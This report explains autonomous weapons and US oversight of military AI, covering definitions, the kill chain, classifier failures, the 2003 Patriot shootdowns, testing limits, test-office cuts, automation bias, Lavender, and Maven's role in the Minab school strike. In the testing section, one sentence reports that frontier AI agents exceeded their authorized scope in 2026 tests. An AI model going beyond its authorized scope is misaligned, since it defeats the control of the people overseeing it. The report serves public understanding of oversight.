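# Autonomous weapons and US oversight of military AI under great-power competition

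## What autonomous weapons are and what oversight means

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack a target without further human action once a person has activated it. The US military has had some since the 1980s, mostly guns and missiles that shoot down incoming fire. Newer designs go out and search for targets, which cheap drones and image-recognition software have made practical. Russia is reportedly trying such weapons in Ukraine, and the United States is buying them in competition with China and Russia. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed their adoption, with initial capability due by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

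Oversight means that people outside the unit that fires a weapon can examine, limit or stop its development and use. The central US document is Directive 3000.09 (the Directive), which the Department of Defense (the Pentagon) issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War.

### Three kinds of weapon and one kind of software

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by whether a person or the machine selects the target, and hardly at all by how sophisticated the machine is.

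A semi-autonomous weapon system may track, identify and rank potential targets and time the shot, but it engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Switchblade 600 is an American loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators mostly piloted the earlier versions and handed over control only for the final dive, when the drone could keep chasing the chosen target even if the radio link failed.

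Once activated, an autonomous weapon system needs no human decision about which target to attack. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar emissions and attacks their source without anyone choosing the particular radar.

An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it work and stop it. The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship's last-ditch gun against missiles, is one when it runs automatically. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that it can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. The Navy uses the gun because of that speed, which also leaves a supervising sailor very little time to stop it.

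Target-recommendation systems find, rank or propose targets but do not fire. The Pentagon's main one is the Maven Smart System, which US Central Command used in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Horowitz and Kahn insist that such software is not a weapon. The Directive, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, applies only to weapons, so on their reading it does not cover software that helps US forces choose what to strike.

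The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear than the definitions suggest. An operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The Directive's example is a particular formation of enemy tanks; a model of tank does not qualify. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear under the Directive whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

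Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous also depends on how its users intend to operate it. Anduril, a US defense company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but in 2023 its chief executive described operators making the final call on each attack. Used this way, the drone is semi-autonomous, though its users could presumably choose to operate it as an autonomous weapon without building a new drone.

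### The kill chain

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. US forces usually count six steps, which follow the larger decision to start the operation.

| Step | What happens | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors pick up a possible target | Decide where to search and for what |
| Fix | Analysts or software establish what it is and where | Check the identification |
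| Track | Sensors follow it | Watch, and drop it if something looks wrong |
| Target | Someone, or something, selects it for attack | Decide, unless the weapon is autonomous |
| Engage | The weapon attacks | Stop it, if the weapon has a working link and there is time |
| Assess | Analysts examine the result | Decide whether to strike again; report a mistake |

Target-recommendation software works in the first four rows. A person still approves the target, but the software draws up the list of options. The value of that approval depends on how much time and information the person has.

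A person still makes the decision to use force with an autonomous weapon, but makes it earlier. That person chooses whether to launch the weapon, over what area, for how long and against what type of object, and circumstances continue to change until it fires. An ordinary homing missile may be just as impossible to recall, but the person who fired it had a particular target in mind.

A strike on 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, shows how hard it can be to say whether a person or a machine selected a target. According to a New York Times investigation summarized in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), Russian operators steered a drone towards a gas station and its software then picked the object to hit, probably propane tanks; three civilians died. Whether a person selected the target depends on whether the target was the gas station, which the operators chose, or the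 tanks, which the software chose.

US planners expect people to move from making decisions towards monitoring AI systems that act first. Unpublished targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026, describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". These statements can both be true because the official was describing current practice.

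### What the law of war asks

The law of war governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its rules apply directly to targeting. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions in attack require commanders to do what is feasible to verify targets, spare civilians, and call off a strike that turns out to be unlawful.

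These duties fall on people. Software that can tell a tank from a truck may help with distinction. Proportionality is harder to delegate to software because it requires weighing the value of hitting a tank at that moment against the harm to a family in the house beside it, and a commander who launched the weapon an hour earlier may not have known about the house.

### Judgment, control and the quarrel over words

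US policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Directive deliberately leaves the appropriate level undefined. A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, theaters and even functions of one weapon. Human judgment means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require manual control, and a commander could in principle exercise all of it before launch.

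Many states and campaign groups want "meaningful human control" instead. They generally mean that a person must understand the situation and be able to affect the particular attack, which is a stricter requirement. A Harpy sent against enemy radars might meet the US standard but not this one. But "meaningful human control" has no agreed definition either, and Just Security considers it equally ambiguous. Adopting it in US policy would settle little unless the policy also specified what the operator must know and be able to do.

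Some of the confusion comes from treating autonomy as a yes-or-no property. Horowitz and Kahn, both former Pentagon advisers or officials in this field, note that people use the same words for a cruise missile that can fly without GPS and a machine that decides on its own whom to kill. They would instead ask how autonomous a weapon is. Even careful writers are sometimes inconsistent. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande first write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest, but later write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

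People also disagree about what counts as part of the weapon. Bondar and Mande want the term "autonomous weapon" to cover any software that can select and engage targets through the drones it commands. Today's Maven would probably not qualify, since people approve its targets. A successor that sent targets straight to a swarm would qualify, so whether it needed Pentagon approval as an autonomous weapon could depend on this definition.

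Governments also have an interest in how autonomous weapons are defined. A broad definition covers defensive guns that navies have used for decades, while a narrow one may exempt nearly every weapon in service. At the UN talks, states argued over whether to include the word "lethal" in the text. The chair kept it and added that a weapon meets the definition even if its use doesn't kill anyone, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

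Those talks did produce an agreed description in September 2026. The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) describes an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross had welcomed the draft elements as a sign of convergence. Turkey joined the consensus but then stated for the record, according to a United Nations transcript, that "control" and "human judgment" in the text create no new legal standard, so the agreement is weaker than the shared wording suggests.

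### Four kinds of oversight

The Pentagon reviews its own weapons, and under the Directive its top officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, a step known as senior review. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security, ordered faster adoption of AI and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the Directive. That period ended in early September, and as far as the public record shows, the 2023 text is still in force.

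Congress can make law, usually through the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). On autonomous weapons, it has so far mostly required the Pentagon to report changes to the Directive, waivers of it, and, once a year, approvals and deployments. It may go further, since a Senate committee backed new rules in the summer (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

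Suppliers can attach terms to what they sell. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over issues including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Kahn attribute part of the dispute to the two sides' different definitions.

States can bind one another by agreement. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and the November 2026 conference extended the talks by two years, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

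### The case for stronger oversight and the case against

People who want stronger US oversight rely on four claims.

1. Errors are costly and hard to foresee. The Directive's own list of causes of failure includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", which no tester can write into a test plan.

2. Rivalry rewards cutting review. The April doctrine gives adversaries' advances in AI as a reason why US forces may need completely autonomous systems. In September Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems, and set a 10-day target for legal reviews of those weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (2026). (This is weak evidence of lost safety. The memo concerns defenses against drones, and part of it only removes duplicate reviews.)

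3. Present US rules are easily changed. The Pentagon can rewrite the Directive without a vote in Congress, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

4. Limits can be had without losing military advantage. The Red Cross, for instance, wants a ban on using autonomous weapons against people. That would leave a ship's gun free to shoot down missiles.

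The fourth claim is more important than its place in the list suggests. Someone could accept the first three and still reject new limits because they think losing a war to a less careful opponent would be worse. The first claim alone might call only for better testing, without any new law.

The opposing argument begins with the harm done by waiting. Most drones depend on a radio link and fail when it is jammed, while a weapon that can complete its mission without the link keeps working. Autonomous weapons also keep people out of danger. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members took 155 aircraft, by Bondar and Mande's account. They argue that Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine and that the United States cannot match this by deliberating: "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." Hegseth made the same point when he announced the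 new command. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, in a speech covered by The Korea Times in *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026).

Supporters of faster fielding also make a humanitarian argument. The US government told other states in 2018 that automating target identification and engagement can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. If that holds in combat, delay would also lead to civilian deaths, though the argument describes the technology's potential rather than its measured effects.

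Supporters of the Pentagon's policy answer that the law of war already applies to all of these weapons and that the Pentagon can keep the policy up to date because it can change it quickly. Horowitz and Kahn object to the dozens of pages of "micro-level regulation" in the Senate's draft NDAA, which they blame partly on confusion between narrow weapon software and the general-purpose AI now in the news. A limit that only the United States observed could also give a rival the advantage, since an outsider looking at a captured drone, or at a whole fleet of them, may be unable to tell whether its operators approve each target.

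## How autonomous weapons fail and what testing can show

An autonomous weapon uses three components to pick a target. A sensor gathers data about an object, a classifier (software that sorts objects into categories) labels it, and a firing rule determines whether the weapon attacks something with that label at that place and time. The weapon may hit the wrong thing because one component breaks. It may also do so when all three work as designed, because the designers did not foresee the situation.

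### From sensor to firing rule

Suppose a commander sends a drone to search ten square kilometers for enemy armored vehicles. Dust, darkness or a low sun can prevent its camera from capturing the features that distinguish a troop carrier from a farm truck.

The classifier then labels what the camera recorded. It tends to do worse on scenes that differ from the images it was trained on, so software trained on images of tanks on open steppe may do badly in a town. Its errors are also hard to predict. Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that relatively small changes in the input to statistical AI can produce substantially different outputs, according to Military Times. He added that people may be unable to reconstruct afterwards how a complex system reached its answer. If so, investigators could know that a drone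 hit the wrong truck and still not know what to fix.

An enemy will look for those small changes. Decoys can draw fire, and netting or odd attachments can make a tank look like something else. Bad weather may confuse the weapon just as much, but an enemy can study the weapon and adjust.

Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose how high the score must be before the weapon treats an object as a target. A lower threshold catches more enemy vehicles but also more civilian ones. The firing rule can limit the damage by confining attacks to a certain area or time. But the commander sets those limits before launch, and a column of refugees may drive into the area afterwards.

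An operator could normally step in when a weapon makes a mistake, but a weapon built to keep working through jamming will often be operating when nobody can correct it. Once it loses its link, it also stops receiving information from other units that might contradict its own sensor.

A software update that fixes one error can introduce another, and test results apply only to the version tested. The Directive calls for new testing after changes. A manufacturer that updates its drones every few weeks must either retest them just as often or rely on results for software it no longer ships.

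Finally, errors can repeat across a fleet. Different soldiers tend to make different mistakes, but a thousand drones with the same classifier will tend to make the same mistake in the same conditions, and may make it at the same time. However, one good correction also fixes all the drones, provided someone notices the error and can update them.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Several of these failures occurred together during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Crews launched the missiles, so the engagements were not strictly autonomous, but software classified the targets and the Army had trained the crews to trust it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, described the operating protocol as "largely automatic".

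On 22 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found contributing faults at every stage.

The battery first sent the aircraft an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault the crew did not know about, most likely a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.

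The software then compared the flight path with its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Those criteria covered the many types found around the world, although only any that Iraq had were relevant. They were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land.

The firing rule allowed the crew to shoot at an apparent anti-radiation missile in self-defense. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery and lacked the wider air picture.

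The British inquiry judged that the crew had about a minute to decide and that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but in either case the crew had very little time to question the software's classification.

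The second shootdown, on 2 April, shows the danger of treating agreement as confirmation. A Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the command center, which labeled its path a missile track. Seconds later another battery made the same mistake. Each report made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", according to a Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The command center ordered two missiles launched, and they killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The summary does not explain the original error, but whatever caused it, matching reports from units using the same kind of system are much weaker evidence than independent reports.

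The Patriot also did what the Army bought it to do, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board rated eight of the engagements certain successes and one a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life. The board considered a largely automatic protocol suitable for heavy missile attacks, but it was a poor match for a war in which the enemy fired few missiles and the coalition flew 41,000 sorties.

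### Why most flagged targets can be wrong

The mix of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles matters because it determines the base rate, which is how common real targets are among everything the weapon detects. In an area with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, a classifier that finds 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 95 military vehicles and 198 non-military ones.

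| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Civilian | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

This classifier labels about 98% of all vehicles correctly, but only 95 of the 293 vehicles it flags, or about 32%, are real targets. A weapon that fired at every flagged vehicle would hit about two civilian vehicles for each military one.

If the same software is used in an area where 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles are military, it flags 950 of those and 180 civilian vehicles, so about 84% of the flagged vehicles are real targets. A commander therefore learns little from a manufacturer's accuracy figure without some estimate of the mix of military and civilian vehicles in the area.

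For 95% of flagged vehicles in the first area to be real targets, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.05%, a fortyfold improvement. A second check could achieve the same result. An equally good and fully independent classifier examining the 293 flagged vehicles would keep about 90 of the real targets and only 4 of the civilian vehicles. But the second check has to fail for different reasons from the first, and the operators tracking the F/A-18 seem to have lacked such a check.

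US Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements, and two of them killed friendly airmen, a rate of 18%. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the two shootdowns also amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties. The rate per engagement is more useful to someone deciding how far to trust the system when it recommends firing.

### What a clean test record proves

An error that happens once in 20,000 flights is very hard to rule out by testing. Suppose a weapon has some unknown chance p of failing in any one trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

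(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

A weapon that passes 300 trials without a failure could still fail 1% of the time. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials if the weapon fails once. Testers would need more than 60,000 clean trials for an error as rare per flight as the Patriot's, and no one is likely to fly that many real aircraft past a missile battery.

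Simulation can supply enough trials, but the calculation assumes that they are independent. A simulator that models dust badly will repeat the error in all 30,000 runs. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the war, which stops being true when the enemy adapts. Thirty thousand trials without a failure against last year's decoys are little evidence of how a weapon will handle next year's. The problem extends beyond target recognition. In tests in 2026, frontier AI agents, the most capable general-purpose systems, exceeded their authorized scope.

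Testing is better at finding faults than at proving there are none, and it did find faults in the Patriot. Hawley writes that a series of operational tests before the war showed that the software misclassified aircraft and missiles. Later upgrades did not fully fix this, and operator training did not include the information. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the software's mistakes but never tested whether they could.

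After the war, the Army developed a software package to fix the deficiencies and put it through an operational test in 2006. By Hawley's account, mistaken shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in that test, and the crews had not received adequate training. The request to release the software mostly did not address those human problems. More trials would not have helped much, because the Army was not acting on the results it already had.

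Combat could provide some of the evidence that a test range can't, but there is little public evidence from Ukraine on how accurately AI recognizes targets. At the September hearing, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn cited the war as an example of AI shortening decisions from hours to minutes, which is evidence of speed rather than accuracy. Even the Zaporizhzhia gas station strike is hard to count as a success or a failure, because the drone's software may have worked as intended if it was meant to find fuel tanks but failed badly if it was meant to find military vehicles. Calculating an error rate would require records from a large number of strikes of what the software was meant to find, what it selected and what was actually there.

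### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

An official with no stake in a weapon's success is more likely to insist on action when test results are bad. In 1983, after failures that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam, Congress created such a post, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The director's office oversees realistic testing of major weapons and reports to the defense secretary and Congress.

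In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. He wrote that it performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of weapons, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), ended contractor support within seven days but let the office request some of it back after 60 days.

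The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results a year later. Authorized civilian positions had fallen from 126 to 30 and then recovered to 45, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The starting figure is uncertain, since a staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to only 89 positions before the cut. The number of weapons programs that the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Part of that drop came from programs that had finished testing or that the Pentagon had canceled or merged, rather than from the staff cuts.

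Two of the losses seem especially relevant to autonomous weapons. Staff told GAO that the office now lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that cuts a drone off from its operator. The reorganization also closed the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The Pentagon protected some technical capacity, since new cyber and space units grew faster than most of the office.

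Many new weapons may never come under the office's oversight. As of February 2026, it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programs on the "middle tier" pathway, a faster route for developing and fielding equipment. Its staff worried that the services might use that route to avoid legally required tests. The figures do not show how many of these programs involve autonomous weapons.

Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter from members of the armed services committees published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The members also complained that staff had no access to a central store of test data for about two months after the contractor support ended.

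The administration wants to cut funding for operational testing further. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) shows $336.1 million for the operational test account in fiscal 2026 and a request for $112.4 million in fiscal 2027, a reduction of two-thirds. Much of the cut is to live-fire testing, which examines how weapons and vehicles behave under real attack. Its funding would fall from $108.1 million to $11 million. The rest of the account, which matters more for checking whether a weapon identifies its targets correctly, would also lose more than half its funding.

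Congress may not agree. For fiscal 2026 it provided about $18 million more than the White House requested for test activities, and negotiators voiced concern about the staff cuts, according to ArcaMax. But a June 2026 House subcommittee bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the account $127.4 million for fiscal 2027, only $15 million above the request. The Senate committee's draft NDAA would add to the office's work by having it check that autonomous weapons function "against adaptive adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association.

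GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not identify a weapon that had done so. Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This may be a reasonable trade for a cheap drone whose usual failure is to miss, since soldiers without the drone are in danger too. It is harder to defend when the failure is an attack on a civilian or an ally, who bears the risk and may gain nothing from the earlier delivery.

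### Machine error compared with human error

No army has shown that its soldiers misidentify a target less than once in 10,000 times. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that autonomous weapons should be compared with people as they actually behave in war, when they are tired, frightened, angry or grieving for friends. A machine feels none of these things. It also has no need to protect itself, so its designers could make it hold fire in an ambiguous situation even at the risk of being destroyed. An army can hardly demand that of a soldier every time. Arkin claims only that machines could be built to behave better than people do, not that they would be free of error.

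The Patriot cases give him some support. The Patriot crew shot down the Tornado because they believed a missile was coming straight at them, and the British inquiry thought a delay would probably have saved it. An unmanned battery could have waited, at least if it was protecting only itself. In the same war, the crew of a US aircraft made the reverse mistake and fired on a Patriot battery they took for an enemy missile site. But the Patriot crew believed they were under attack because software had wrongly labeled the Tornado a missile. A machine without their fear but with the same firing rule would still have acted on that label and fired.

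The September hearing opened with a case that also doesn't clearly support either side. In Kirkuk in 2004, an Army squad leader named Nick Ellison came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A classifier built to detect armed men would have correctly detected two men with a gun. Arkin could answer that a machine would have had less reason to shoot quickly, and that another squad leader might not have waited. But even a machine that waited would have needed some way to recognize that the men were not a threat.

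So far this is mostly an argument about what someone could build. To try to settle it, researchers would have to test people and machines in the same situations under the same rules, including scenes new to both and opponents trying to fool them. They would count missed threats as well as wrongful attacks, since a weapon that never fires makes no wrongful attacks. They should also test a person working with the software. If that combination does best, a machine's advantage over an exhausted soldier working alone is a weak argument for removing the person, except where jamming or speed makes human involvement impossible.

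Combat records would then have to confirm the result, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon is collecting them. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked at the hearing to what extent the Pentagon was verifying target accuracy across thousands of strikes. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that funding had ended for a platform meant to manage data on civilian harm. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Data on near misses could be particularly valuable because they should be far more common than shootdowns and would reveal a weapon's weaknesses sooner.

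## When human approval of a target is a real decision

Adding a person to the kill chain prevents mistakes only if that person can recognize a bad target and stop the strike. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of House members that holds hearings but cannot write laws, spent much of its 16 September 2026 session on this problem. Military Times reported that Anna Mysyshyn told the commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

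### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the authority to refuse, enough time to examine the target, and information that does not come from the software that proposed it. Commanders also need a record of what the reviewer saw and did, so they can check later whether the review was working.

Time is the easiest of these to measure. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, one person can review 48 targets at ten minutes each, or 1,440 at twenty seconds each.

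| Time per target | Targets per person in a shift | People needed to review 1,000 targets in a shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 48 | 21 |
| 2 minutes | 240 | 5 |
| 20 seconds | 1,440 | 1 |

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran campaign, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026). Twenty-one people could have reviewed 1,000 targets for ten minutes each in one eight-hour shift. That is a small staff for an operation of this size, so a lack of time for review is partly a staffing decision.

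More time helps little if the reviewer spends it looking at the same wrong record. Independent information could be a recent satellite image, a list of schools and hospitals, or the opinion of an analyst who has not seen the software's ranking. Some bills in Congress would require confirmation without AI. The reviewer may need independent information for several questions. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes militaries using AI to help choose targets, decide how to attack them and judge the likely civilian harm. A reviewer who checks only that a man is a fighter may also be accepting the software's estimate of how many people live in his building.

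A reviewer's authority to refuse a target depends on procedures and orders as well as rank. If a strike goes ahead unless someone objects, an overworked reviewer approves targets by doing nothing. An order to hit a large number of targets by a deadline can also discourage a reviewer from refusing, even one with the formal right to do so.

The record should show what the software recommended, what evidence the reviewer opened and how long the review took. The approval rate alone is not enough to judge the review, because reviewers who approve 98% of recommendations may have excellent software or may not be checking it. Commanders could find out which by adding known mistakes to the queue during exercises and counting how many the reviewers catch. Mysyshyn recommended something similar at the hearing. She wanted tests under realistic time pressure, including whether operators can interrupt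 the system and whether investigators can trace its decisions.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead someone to act on bad advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

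Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails, practiced five times with feedback, and then identified ten more aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and each aircraft was partly hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

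Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. The rate of switching on AI advice also varied with skill at the task, from more than 25% for people who got every practice round wrong to 18% for those with a perfect score.

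These differences are modest, and the factors in the main model explained only about 2% of the variation in who switched. Switching was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army academy that trains future officers, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison focused on the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to get the right answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%, but those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

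Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably too high. They say they kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, would produce about 524 rounds with advice before any exclusions, and they counted 516. The 45% therefore seems to include people who were right from the start and kept their answer.

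The cadets' results suggest that training helps, but the cadets were volunteers earning a little course credit, with no commander waiting for an answer. The AI in the experiment was also wrong far more often than an army would accept, which may have kept them alert. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier research review that found people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate. If so, improving targeting software could make its users worse at catching the mistakes that remain. Neither experiment measured errors of omission, which turned out to matter in Iran.

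### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that Israeli software called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Their sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

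Kahn and colleagues accept that Israel used Lavender to generate targeting recommendations. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike was probably wrong. In their view, the way Israel used Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before an attack, which is a matter of Israel's rules of engagement.

How long reviewers typically spent on a target remains in dispute, and only Israeli records could settle it. If Kahn and colleagues' explanation is right, much of the blame lies with the commanders who set the rules rather than with the reviewers. Steve Feldstein made a similar point at the September hearing, saying that if commanders decide a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, the software works within that decision. Mysyshyn gave the example of a targeting process that assumes certain demographic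 traits make someone a lawful target, an assumption that AI would not correct.

### Maven and the 2026 Iran campaign

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. Officials told Bloomberg that staff used to need hours to list proposed targets and check how each one served the aims of an operation. Before the attack on Iran, staff used Maven to do much of that work in minutes.

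US forces also used Maven to generate and rank targets during the campaign, according to a Washington Post report that The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarizes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said people kept final authority over what to attack and when. As far as the public record shows, the Pentagon has not said which AI models, including commercial ones, contributed to which targets. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the September hearing that information about military AI has often come from reporters and whistleblowers instead of governments.

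### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at one point suggested Iran was to blame. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

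Evidence about AI's role is weaker. The Pentagon started a full inquiry in March but has not released its findings, so outsiders rely on what unnamed officials who worked on it told Bloomberg.

By their account, the error began years before Maven became central to US targeting. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. It seems to have had walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and brightly painted walls. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and logged them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site therefore went into Maven with the other potential targets under its old military classification, and the school was among the targets recommended for the first day.

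The officials said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, staff made an error of omission, because they seem to have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the record was sound.

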